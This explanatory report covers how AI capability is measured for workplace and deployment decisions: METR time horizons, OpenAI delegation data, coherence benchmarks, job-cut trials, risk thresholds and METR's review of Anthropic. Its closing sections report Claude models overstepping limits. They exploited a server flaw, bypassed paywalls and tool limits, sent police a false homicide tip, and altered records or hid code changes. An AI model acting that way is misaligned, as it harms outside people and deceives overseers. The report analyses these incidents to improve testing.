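The acceptance rate is therefore about 9%, half of what the judge reported, and the reviewers read 100 documents instead of 1,000. This estimate depends heavily on the single acceptance among the rejected documents. It would be about 7% with no acceptances and about 12% with three, so an employer that needs a more precise estimate would need to check more of the rejected documents.

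The reviewers would also have to repeat the review for each new model, because the Center for AI Safety's experience shows that a correction based on old models can fail on new ones. The employer should also include some of its own employees' documents without labelling them, as METR did with human code. If the reviewers reject a third of those too, part of the AI's low acceptance rate is due to the reviewers rather than the AI's work.

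## How to test whether a whole project holds together

A reviewer who reads a project's documents one at a time can approve them all without noticing that the budget contradicts the schedule. A good project needs whole-project coherence, meaning that its parts agree with each other and with the project's purpose, and continue to agree after something changes. Most research on long AI tasks has measured how long the tasks take people, which is related to coherence but different.

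### What task length measures

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of this kind. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the human time. In simplified form the curve is

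*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half.

The measure partly captures the ability to keep work consistent. METR wouldn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that only makes sense to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

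METR designed its tasks to be self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. The people it timed also knew little about the software beforehand, so METR recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours. Somebody familiar with the project might need much less time. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) adds that most human tasks lasting months require collaboration, unlike its own tasks. It also asks whether an AI system with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback or entirely alone, but it has no tasks that could answer this.

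### METR's November 2026 update

By May 2026 the best models were too capable for the test to measure reliably, and METR warned that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the test with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays the main results from the news outlet The Information, recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year.

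The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But people differ a lot in how fast they work. If METR's testers were systematically fast or slow by a typical amount, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3, so the true value of a 40-hour horizon could be as low as 17 hours or as high as 92.

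Doubling an AI's time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

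Some of METR's new tasks require judgment and have no quick way to check the answer. In one, models design new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers rate them. Summaries disagree about the result. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the models' evaluations useful. It also reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Faisal's article says no model cleared the bar.

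These accounts might both be true. A design could be just good enough to meet METR's standard and still not help researchers who already have better ideas. Or the harsher statement may describe most of the models and the milder one only the newest. Either way, models have improved at this task but are at best borderline, well below their performance in software, where they finish week-long tasks.

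In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. That task probably used a dataset of rated conceptual arguments that METR (2026) had already included in its September evaluation of Opus 5.5. Neither task is much like running a project, but both lack the automatic check that makes coding easier to train and test.

An earlier METR result is closer to project work. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. On a more open-ended research task, however, it chose poorly which measures of success to pursue and which information to prioritise. Someone who makes that mistake in the first week of a project can do the rest correctly and still deliver the wrong thing. METR (2026) wrote that the newer Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step up from Fable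 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but this doesn't show whether it also sets better priorities.

### Long projects that are easy and short ones that are hard

The time horizon is based on the assumption that tasks are harder for AI when they take people longer. The Center for AI Safety concluded that a time horizon fits the freelance projects in its Remote Labor Index poorly, because AI success doesn't fall as projects get longer. The models couldn't transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled professional can do quickly, but they could finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

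The evidence against the assumption is weaker than it seems because the models rarely succeeded. Splitting Fable 5's roughly 38 successes among four groups of projects by length would leave only nine or ten in each, so chance could hide a moderate decline in success on longer projects. The index also mixes many kinds of work, so long projects might be harder than short ones within architecture and within animation even if the two fields combined show no trend.

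The finding still gives employers a reason not to apply a horizon measured on software to other work. A model with a 40-hour horizon on software could fail at a two-hour job because it can't hear a wrong note.

### What happened when OpenAI's staff delegated real tasks

Companies can also record what happens when their own staff hand work to AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) covers its research organisation. An AI classifier read records of staff sessions with coding agents, estimated how long each task would have taken a person, and judged whether the agent had succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but staff had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

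How often people step in to help the agents matters a great deal when an employer is deciding whether to keep the staff. Suppose agents finish 60 of 100 long tasks, with people stepping in on 33 of those 60. The success rate is 60%, but without help the agents would have finished only 27 tasks, or perhaps a few more if some of the help was unnecessary.

In November OpenAI published a second set of measurements. Agents completed an estimated 46% of delegated two-to-four-hour tasks in October without anyone stepping in, up from 23% in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports 79% success at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at programming for inference, which means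 running a finished model for its users.

These rates are much lower than METR's horizon would suggest. Fitting METR's curve to the two October figures, with the tasks placed at about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. These values are rough because two points are too few to test whether the curve fits.

The technology writer Ramez Naam makes a similar comparison in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). Naam extrapolates METR's data to September 2026 and gets an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times Naam's central estimate from OpenAI's own records, which would be 12 minutes. When Naam compares the same models, the ratio falls to 33. Naam attributes the gap to a bias in benchmarks toward tasks that a machine can mark right or wrong.

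That is probably part of it. But Naam derived the 26.7 hours from a general index of AI capabilities rather than taking it from METR, and an error in the conversion would change the ratio. As Naam discusses, some real tasks may also be impossible, such as getting an unworkable experiment to work. If 15% of delegated tasks are impossible, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. This could drastically shorten the 80% horizon without the agent being any less able.

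### How delegation changes the success rate

OpenAI's staff choose which tasks to give to agents, so the success rate depends on those choices as well as on the agents' ability. Suppose agents succeed at 80% of monitoring tasks and 25% of programming tasks, and neither rate changes. In March, staff delegate 20 monitoring tasks and 80 programming tasks, and the agents complete 36 of the 100. By October, staff have learned what the agents are good at and delegate 60 monitoring tasks and 40 programming tasks. The agents now complete 58, so the overall success rate has risen by 22 points even though the agents are no better at either kind of task.

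The bias can also go the other way, because people who come to trust an agent may start giving it the awkward tasks they used to keep. That would hold the success rate down while the agent improves. The Rundown AI notes that the rise in OpenAI's success rate could reflect both better models and better choices about what to delegate. The September report found that staff were delegating more long and high-level tasks over time. The rise may therefore understate the improvement, but nobody outside OpenAI can work out by how much.

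OpenAI introduced a further bias by leaving out sessions whose outcome the classifier could not determine. A repaired program usually has a clear outcome, whereas a recommendation about which experiment to run next may not have one for months. If agents do worse at recommendations, leaving out those sessions makes the agents look better than they are.

An employer could correct for much of this by giving the AI system a random sample of all the work that arrives in a month, including work that staff would have kept for themselves. Repeating the test with the same mix of tasks would show whether the system had improved. Testing this way would waste some time on tasks that staff already know the system can't do, which is presumably why people don't do it unless asked.

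### Benchmarks in which early work affects later work

A few benchmarks test whether an AI system can deal with the results of its own earlier decisions, or at least whether it can make many changes that work together. *SWE-EVO* (2025) gives a coding agent the release notes for a new version of an established program and asks it to implement everything they describe. The 48 tasks involve changes to about 21 files on average. In the first results, GPT-5 completed about 21% of them, compared with 65% on SWE-bench Verified, where each problem is a single fix. However, the agent starts from good code written by people, so it never has to work with its own earlier mistakes.

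*SlopCodeBench* (2026) has an agent write a program, then repeatedly extend its own code to meet new requirements. An early shortcut may pass the first tests but make later requirements very hard to meet. None of the 11 models in the first results completed any of the 20 problems from start to finish, and in most runs the code became more repetitive as it grew.

In *Vending-Bench* (2025), from the AI testing company Andon Labs, an agent runs a simulated vending machine business. It begins with $500, pays a daily fee, emails suppliers, orders stock and sets prices over several months. Each decision is easy, but an agent that forgets an order will buy the same stock twice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it. Yet every model had some runs that collapsed, for example because the model treated an order as delivered before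 the stock had arrived and never recovered.

All these scores come from models that are now several generations old, so they are weak evidence of what AI can do in late 2026, but the test designs are less dated. *Vending-Bench* in particular shows why an average score is inadequate for this kind of work, since it may not distinguish a business that usually prospers but occasionally fails from one that is always mediocre. None of the three tests includes a client whose wishes are unclear or a colleague who has to take over the result.

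### A two-week project as a test

A test of a whole project can use fairly ordinary materials. For example, the project could be to plan an office move for a company with 180 staff, who will leave two offices for a new one at the end of June. An experienced office manager would need about two weeks, or 80 hours. The AI system has to deliver a floor plan, a budget, a schedule, a recommendation for the removal contract and a notice to staff.

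**The brief.** The client's first message gives the date, the budget and the list of documents. It leaves out three facts that affect the plan. The finance team can't move in the last week of a quarter, 30 people share desks because they mostly work from home, and a colleague who uses a wheelchair needs a desk near the lift. A competent person would ask about scheduling limits, desk sharing and accessibility.

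**The client.** A person plays the client, using a written sheet of facts. They answer the AI system's questions in their own words and volunteer nothing. If the system asks whether any team has dates to avoid, the client tells it about finance, but if it asks only whether the date is correct, the client says yes. An AI model could play the part more cheaply, but a person should read the transcripts, because a helpful model may volunteer facts.

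The system gets about 80 files, most of them irrelevant. They include two staff lists, and the newer one is correct. The lease on one old office requires three months' notice. An email about parking mentions in its last line that the lift in the new building will be out of service on a Saturday in June.

After the system submits a complete first draft, the landlord announces that the third floor, with 60 desks, will open two months late. This change should follow the draft rather than come on a fixed day, because AI systems work much faster than people and might otherwise finish before it arrives. The delay means that 60 people must stay behind, one lease must run longer, the removal firm must come twice, and the budget and staff notice are wrong.

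An office manager who has never seen the project, called the successor, receives the finished folder and has to run the move from it. The testers present 12 events in order, such as a call from the removal firm asking which floor to unload first. The successor may consult only the folder, as if whoever made the plan had left the company.

At least two experienced people should do the same project under the same conditions, to provide a human baseline like the one in METR's study of maintainers.

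### Four measures and two systems

Before testing any system, the test's designers list 40 facts that should appear in more than one document, such as the number of desks and the date each team moves. A contradiction is a fact with different values in different places. A program can find some contradictions, but a person has to catch those that are not stated as explicitly, such as the promise in a notice that "everyone" will have a desk in June.

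The testers also list 15 commitments that the landlord's news doesn't affect, including the desk near the lift and the finance team's dates. The score is the number of these that the final plan still meets. A system that ignored the news would score well on this measure, so the testers separately check that the plan changed where it should have.

Repair time is the number of minutes an experienced person takes to get the documents into a state they would be willing to send. It includes the time spent looking for faults, which may be longer than the time spent fixing them. The repaired folder then goes to the successor. A delayed failure is an event that the plan can't handle, or handles wrongly, even after the repair. The repair comes first because the faults that cost an employer most are often the ones a reviewer didn't see.

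Here are invented results for two systems. Both also did 20 separate tasks of the same kind, such as drawing up a budget from a complete list of costs, and passed the same number.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tasks passed, of 20 | 17 | 17 |
| Questions to the client | 14 | 3 |
| Contradictions, of 40 shared facts | 2 | 11 |
| Commitments kept after the change, of 15 | 14 | 9 |
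| Repair time | 180 minutes | 1,140 minutes |
| Delayed failures, of 12 events | 1 | 4 |

System A keeps a record of its decisions and checks every document against it when something changes. System B writes budgets and schedules just as well. But when the landlord's news came, System B rewrote the schedule and the floor plan but not the budget, which still shows both leases ending in June. A grader who saw only that budget would find nothing wrong with it.

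To compare the systems with an employee, the measures have to be turned into hours:

hours saved = *H* − (*Q* + *R* + *D* × *c*)

*H* is the time an employee would need, including fixing their own mistakes. *Q* is the client's time answering questions, *R* is repair time, *D* is the number of delayed failures, and *c* is the number of hours each one takes up. Suppose the client spends two hours on A's questions and half an hour on B's, and each delayed failure takes up six hours. A then needs 2 + 3 + 6 = 11 hours of human time and saves 69 of the 80. B needs 0.5 + 19 + 24 = 43.5 hours and saves 36.5.

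B is still worth giving to the office manager because it saves almost half the work, but that saving doesn't justify dismissing the manager. An employer who knew only that both systems passed 17 of 20 tasks couldn't tell these situations apart.

The result is sensitive to *c*. B stops saving time once a delayed failure takes up more than about 15 hours, and a missed lease notice could easily take up more than that. Some failures can't be measured in hours of office work. If the plan puts the colleague who uses a wheelchair on a floor they can't reach, the testers should report that separately rather than hide it in an average.

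One project is also too little evidence. The difference between one and four delayed failures out of 12 could easily be chance, and several of the four might come from a single wrong assumption about the lease. Repeating the same project helps less than adding a different one, because a system that overlooks the email about parking will probably overlook it each time. Ten projects with three runs each would be a reasonable start.

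The human time required isn't prohibitive. A run takes about 24 hours: about 11 for repair, 8 for the successor, 4 for counting contradictions and 1 for the client. Thirty runs take about 720 hours, less than half the time that experts spent grading each model for the first GDPval results. Building the projects takes extra work, and the designers would have to keep them private, because a model may already have information about the lift if the office move has been published online.

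### Trying the AI beside staff before any cut

A simulated office move includes only the surprises its designers thought of, while a workplace trial can also include ones they didn't foresee. In the trial, AI works on the organisation's real projects while the staff who normally do them are still there. A random draw decides which projects it gets, because staff would otherwise tend to give it the easy ones.

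In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks from their own projects, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. The 19% figure is out of date because today's tools are much stronger. But developers probably still misjudge their own speed, which is a good reason to time them instead of asking them.

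That trial measured AI as an assistant, as did the rollout of the support assistant to more than 5,000 customer service workers. Neither could show what would happen with fewer workers. A trial meant to inform a job cut has to include the smaller team. For example, an employer with 30 service agents could compare three arrangements, switching between them at random from week to week:

1. All 30 agents work without the AI system.
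2. All 30 agents work with it.
3. Twenty agents work with it, and the other ten do something else but can be called back.

The most useful result is the number of times the 20 have to call for help. If nobody records those calls, the trial will have the same flaw as a pilot in which staff quietly correct the AI's answers. Commonwealth Bank's managers would probably have learned a lot from a few weeks of the third arrangement.

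| | Simulated project | Trial beside staff |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Hundreds of hours of expert time per model, after the projects are built | Staff time over months, plus the risk of errors that reach customers |
| Repeatability | Good, since every model gets the same facts and the same change | Poor, since demand, staff and software change during the trial |
| Realism | Limited to surprises that the designers included | High for this employer, uncertain for any other |
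| Slow failures | Simulated by the successor's events | Visible only if the trial lasts long enough |

The last row is a serious limitation for work like Ford's, because a three-month trial can't reveal a connector that shakes loose in the second year. Even for faults that appear quickly, an AI system that completes *n* projects without a serious failure could still plausibly have a true failure rate as high as about 3/*n*, which is 5% for 60 projects.

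Trials are also slow compared with AI progress. If the horizon on software tasks doubles every 3.6 months, a model's maker will have replaced it by the end of a six-month trial. The employer can rerun the simulated projects on the new model within a few weeks, and repeat only the part of the trial where the old model did badly. It makes sense to run the simulation first in any case, because a system that loses track of the simulated office move shouldn't be given a real one.

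### Turning reversals into test cases

Employers that bring people back have records of real work that went wrong, which benchmark designers lack. To serve as a test, a record needs the original request, the files that existed that day, the AI system's output, and a note of who found the fault, when, and how long it took to fix. The designers then remove everything written later, since an email complaining about the mistake would reveal the answer. Somebody who wasn't involved should also try the case, to check that a person could have got it right from the same material.

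Ford's design reviews would be an excellent source of test cases. Each drawing in which a veteran found a weak point could become a case, with the later repair as the answer. The test would also need many drawings without faults, because otherwise a system could get full marks by calling every design faulty. Klarna could supply customers' questions about rejected applications. Running each question with and without the customer's record would show whether a model fails because it is weak or because it lacks the record. Commonwealth Bank's reversal wouldn't provide this kind of test case, because its known mistake was managers' forecast about calls.

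A test made only of such cases would be too pessimistic. Every one is there because some AI system failed at it, usually an older one, and the ordinary cases that went well have left no record. Suppose a new model handles half of the cases from reversals and 98% of ordinary ones. If cases like those from the reversals make up 3% of the real work, its overall success rate is

0.03 × 50% + 0.97 × 98% ≈ 96.6%

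An employer needs the 96.6% to help estimate how much work will be left for people, and the 50% to identify which work that will be. The 3% has to come from the employer's own files, because a collection of failures can't show how common failures are.

Few companies will volunteer these records, because they contain customers' details, designs that competitors would like to see, and evidence of an embarrassing decision. An industry body could collect them under an agreement to remove names, much as airlines share reports of near misses. Failing that, an employer can keep its own records. When a supplier offers a better model, the employer could test it on the 50 cases the previous one failed before deciding which staff it still needs.

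## What the gaps mean for estimates of deployment risk

A company may overestimate an AI system because the benchmark it relied on left out the hard cases, and then cut jobs it still needs. When the company brings people back, onlookers may make the opposite mistake and assume that a system that can't do office work can't be dangerous. Both are mistakes about deployment risk, the likelihood and severity of harm from using an AI system. Avoiding them requires separate assessments of whether the system will fail at its assigned work and whether its abilities could cause serious harm. A poor test result can raise serious concern about failure at the work while providing very little evidence about the system's ability to cause harm.

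### What failures cost

The expected loss from failures at work is a sum over the types of case that the system handles:

expected loss = sum of (number of cases × failure rate × cost per failure)

Suppose a bank gives a bot 100,000 customer requests a year (an invented figure). The benchmark the bank relied on covered simple questions and disputed charges, but not calls from customers while a thief is emptying their accounts.

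| Type of request | Number a year | Failure rate | Cost per failure | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple questions | 70,000 | 1% | $5 | $3,500 |
| Disputed charges | 29,500 | 4% | $50 | $59,000 |
| Fraud in progress | 500 | 20% | $4,000 | $400,000 |

On the two request types in the benchmark, the bot succeeds 98.1% of the time. Including the fraud calls lowers that only to 98.0%, but it raises the expected loss from $62,500 to $462,500. Fraud calls are one request in 200 but account for 86% of the loss. A pilot could easily miss the problem too, because a random sample of 200 requests has a 37% chance of containing no fraud calls.

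People also make mistakes, so the bank should compare the bot with its staff. If staff fail on 2% of simple questions and 5% of everything else, their errors cost $180,750 a year. The best arrangement seems to be for the bot to take the questions and disputes and for people to take the fraud calls, at a cost of $162,500.

But the bot answers first, so it has to recognise fraud calls to pass them on. If it passes on 90% of them and mishandles the other 50, the total loss is $352,500, nearly twice the loss with staff alone. Counting only errors, the bot has to recognise about 99% of fraud calls for the split to lose less than an all-human service. The bank might accept more errors in exchange for a lower wage bill, though customers who lost their savings would probably object.

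An annual average also doesn't show how failures cluster. A hundred mishandled fraud calls in a year could be spread out at about two a week, or they could all happen in one weekend. Every copy of a bot has the same weaknesses, so a thief who discovers a phrase that gets past the bot could use that phrase against a hundred customers in a weekend. Human agents share some blind spots too, but a trick that works on one will often fail on the next.

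### Why a job cut is hard to undo

If a new version of the bot turns out to be faulty, the bank can reinstall the old one the same day. But it can't get back all the staff the bot replaced, because some will have found other jobs. Their replacements need months of training before they know what the old staff knew, including things nobody wrote down. Ford lost some of its experienced engineers before it could put their knowledge into its automated systems.

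Workers who return may cost more. In SHL's survey, 51% of workers asked to return said they would want a substantial pay rise, 42% wanted assurances about job security, and 40% wanted to know how the company would use AI in the role, according to SmarterArticles. Among American respondents, 30% also wanted an apology or acknowledgement from leadership. These figures show what workers wanted, not what employers agreed to, and they come from the same survey that gave an implausible number of replaced workers.

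A simple calculation shows when this makes a trial worthwhile. Let *q* be the chance that a job cut will fail, *F* the net cost of a failed cut, and *D* the savings that the employer gives up by running a trial first. If the trial reliably reveals whether the cut would fail, it is worth running when

*q* × *F* > (1 − *q*) × *D*

Suppose the bank wants to cut ten jobs at $60,000 each. A three-month trial with the staff still in place delays $150,000 of savings. A failed cut costs $400,000 in redundancy pay, recruitment, training and bad service, after subtracting the wages saved in the meantime. The trial is worth running if the chance of failure is above 27%. For a software change that the bank could reverse for $10,000, the chance of failure would have to be above 94%. An employer that treats a job cut like a software update will therefore run too few trials.

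No trial is fully reliable, and one that misses slow faults is worth less than this. The bank could instead reduce *F*, for example by moving the ten agents to other work for six months with an agreement that it can call them back.

### Why failing at a job is weak reassurance

Replacing a worker requires an AI system to succeed nearly every time, whereas some kinds of harm require it to succeed only once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then over *n* attempts

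chance that all succeed = *p*ⁿ

chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Success rate per attempt | All ten succeed | At least one of ten succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Practically never | 40% |
| 30% | 0.0006% | 97% |
| 90% | 35% | Practically always |
| 99% | 90% | Practically always |

An employer would stop using a system that succeeds 30% of the time, but the same system would be excellent for somebody trying to break into a computer network, because they can run it again and again at little cost.

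Real attempts aren't independent, because an AI system tends to fail repeatedly at the same tasks, as METR's repeated runs showed. So a 30% success rate may mean that the system always succeeds on three targets out of ten and never on the other seven. Ten attempts on a single target would then have only a 30% chance of success. A service agent faces this limit because it can't swap a customer's problem for an easier one. But an attacker who doesn't care which target falls can try ten different ones, which brings the chance of at least one success back to 97%.

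Two other conditions have to hold. The attacker must be able to tell which attempt worked, which is easy when a password opens an account and hard when the output is a long set of technical instructions with one error in it. The failures also have to go unpunished. If each failed attempt has a probability *d* of getting the attacker caught and stopped, the chance of succeeding before that happens is

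*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *d*)

If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and each failure carries a 20% chance of being caught, an attacker who keeps trying until caught eventually succeeds 68% of the time. With a 5% chance of success per attempt, this falls to 21%. Monitoring therefore becomes less effective as systems' success rates rise.

A model can cause harm without a malicious user. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports on a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute with the usual safeguards switched off. In nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the test's scope that affected real people and organisations.

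### Capability thresholds

AI developers have written safety frameworks that connect tests of dangerous abilities to precautions. The developer names an ability that would make a model much more dangerous, such as giving real help to somebody building a biological weapon, defines a threshold for it, and tests new models for signs of it. The developer promises that if a model crosses the threshold, it will add stronger protections, such as blocking certain requests and making the model harder to steal, before releasing the model or continuing to use it.

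Some developers apply stricter protections before they are sure a model needs them. Anthropic did this in 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, although it had not determined that the model had definitively crossed the threshold requiring them. This is sensible because a good score is fairly strong evidence that a model has an ability, but a bad score may only mean that the testers gave it poor tools or too few attempts. Underestimating a model in this way can make an employer miss a useful product, but in a safety test it can lead a developer to release a dangerous model with weak protections.

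A different problem arises when every new strong model gets close to full marks on a test, because the test can no longer measure how much better the newest one is. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that its most concrete task-based evaluations had begun to "saturate" in this way. Anthropic lowered its confidence in its own assessment for this reason.

Developers therefore also look at what happens when their staff use the models. Anthropic has reported that its typical engineer merges eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Such evidence includes the messy context that benchmarks leave out, but it has its own weaknesses. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and not their quality.

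Staff surveys can be weak evidence about deployment risk. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from a model automating research was very low, based partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence either way, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on its own later tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

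METR also criticized Anthropic's question of whether the model could fully automate research, pointing out that AI could speed research up a great deal well before it could do all of it. This bears directly on reversed job cuts, because an AI system that fails to replace a researcher may still make research much faster.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026 METR published its findings on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own work. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold for this. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that it has two parts:

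1. Anthropic observes or expects its models' capabilities to improve twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI was contributing much.
2. This is plausibly due to AI doing the research, not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

METR had unusually good access to Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks there, from August to October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models.

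METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the acceleration.

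The main public evidence is an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have climbed this index 1.9 times as fast as before (METR's 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. For models from all developers, the figure is 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations for this lower figure. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

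Outsiders can't check much more than this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster, which is plausible, and METR published a table of the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. But the public has to trust METR's judgment on the most important points, and METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

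Even with perfect access, METR might not have been able to determine whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold, because a range from 1.3 to 3 includes values on both sides of the threshold of two. METR also compared the past year with an average over 19 months, while the policy's baseline is the fastest earlier period. If progress was unusually fast for part of those 19 months, the ratio under the policy would be lower than METR's.

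Anthropic's statements show how much wording can matter. In August the company publicly reported a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the document was less certain, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. The public statement was accurate, but "about two" would have informed readers much better. In a separate review of that document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold for an early warning.

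Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thinks Anthropic has now crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold too. She also works out how much AI must be helping the researchers for progress to double. Suppose half of progress comes from better algorithms and half from growth in computing power. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double total progress. Research on algorithms needs both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so tripling output takes nine times as much labour. After allowing for the easiest discoveries running out, Cotra roughly estimates that AI now makes each researcher's labour ten times as productive.

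Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. The match is weak support, because METR had already warned that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. The calculation is more useful for showing how a very large gain on tasks can lead to only a modest gain in the final result, as when programmers' code grew much faster than their releases. It also shows that the modest gain can still be important. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself. AI had apparently helped to double the pace even though it could not fully replace the people doing the work.

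### Unintended actions on real websites

Some harm becomes visible only when an AI system is connected to the outside world. In Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, the company described four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
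- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to avoid the limits of a tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that in one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a homicide tip, claiming to have seen someone who matched a description. Anthropic says that the cases it has found so far had minimal real-world impact, and it considers them much less severe than cybersecurity incidents it reported earlier in the year.

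A benchmark could easily have counted some of these actions as successes. If the task is to retrieve a figure from a website and the grader checks only the figure, a model that gets past a paywall scores higher than one that stops and says it has no access. A more capable model could then score higher and pose more risk. To catch the behaviour, a test designer would have had to anticipate the paywall and decide what the model should do about it.

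Even a copy of the police website that recorded the false tip would not have shown whether the police could recognise it as false, or how long anyone would take to notice. Both determine how much harm a tip does, and they depend on people outside the test.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders but makes the tests less realistic, so the next such behaviour may first appear when customers use the model. One remedy is to turn each incident into a test. Anthropic makes a similar argument on its Alignment Science Blog, where it discusses AI agents that altered records or hid a code change. It says a concrete case lets developers measure similar failures and build safeguards against them.

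### Do the reversals mean that danger is further off?

Some people take the reversals as a sign that AI will disrupt work slowly. Brand and Burnham made a careful version of this argument. They expected that even if AI got full marks on the benchmarks of paid work, people would still have to plan, delegate and check. Bill Driscoll of Robert Half made a stronger claim, telling Bussewitz that critical thinking, collaboration, creativity and institutional knowledge "are things that AI just can't replicate". Driscoll's firm earns money when companies hire people, and "can't" is too strong when AI has improved so much at these things.

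The same reasoning can apply to harmful projects, because many of them are also long. Someone building a weapon has to obtain materials, carry out laboratory steps that depend on tacit knowledge, and keep the effort consistent and secret for months. An AI that loses track of an office move would probably lose track of this too. The repeated-attempt calculation doesn't apply, because the attacker needs every stage to work and may not find out until the end which one failed. A reversal caused by poor coherence would therefore be some reassurance about this kind of harm.

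The opposing view is that this evidence comes from older systems. Klarna's first assistant and the products that employers judged in Orgvue's first survey date from 2024 or earlier. The best automation rate on the Remote Labor Index has since risen from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year. Progress also extends to messier tasks. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude's success rate on Anthropic's hardest and least-specified coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. Kinniment and colleagues say that abilities are improving rapidly while becoming harder to measure.

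The public may also be judging AI progress by the wrong models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that a chart of released models alone could show one jump followed by progress at the old rate. The acceleration becomes clear only when the chart includes models Anthropic has kept internal. An employer's experience with a product it bought last year is even more out of date.

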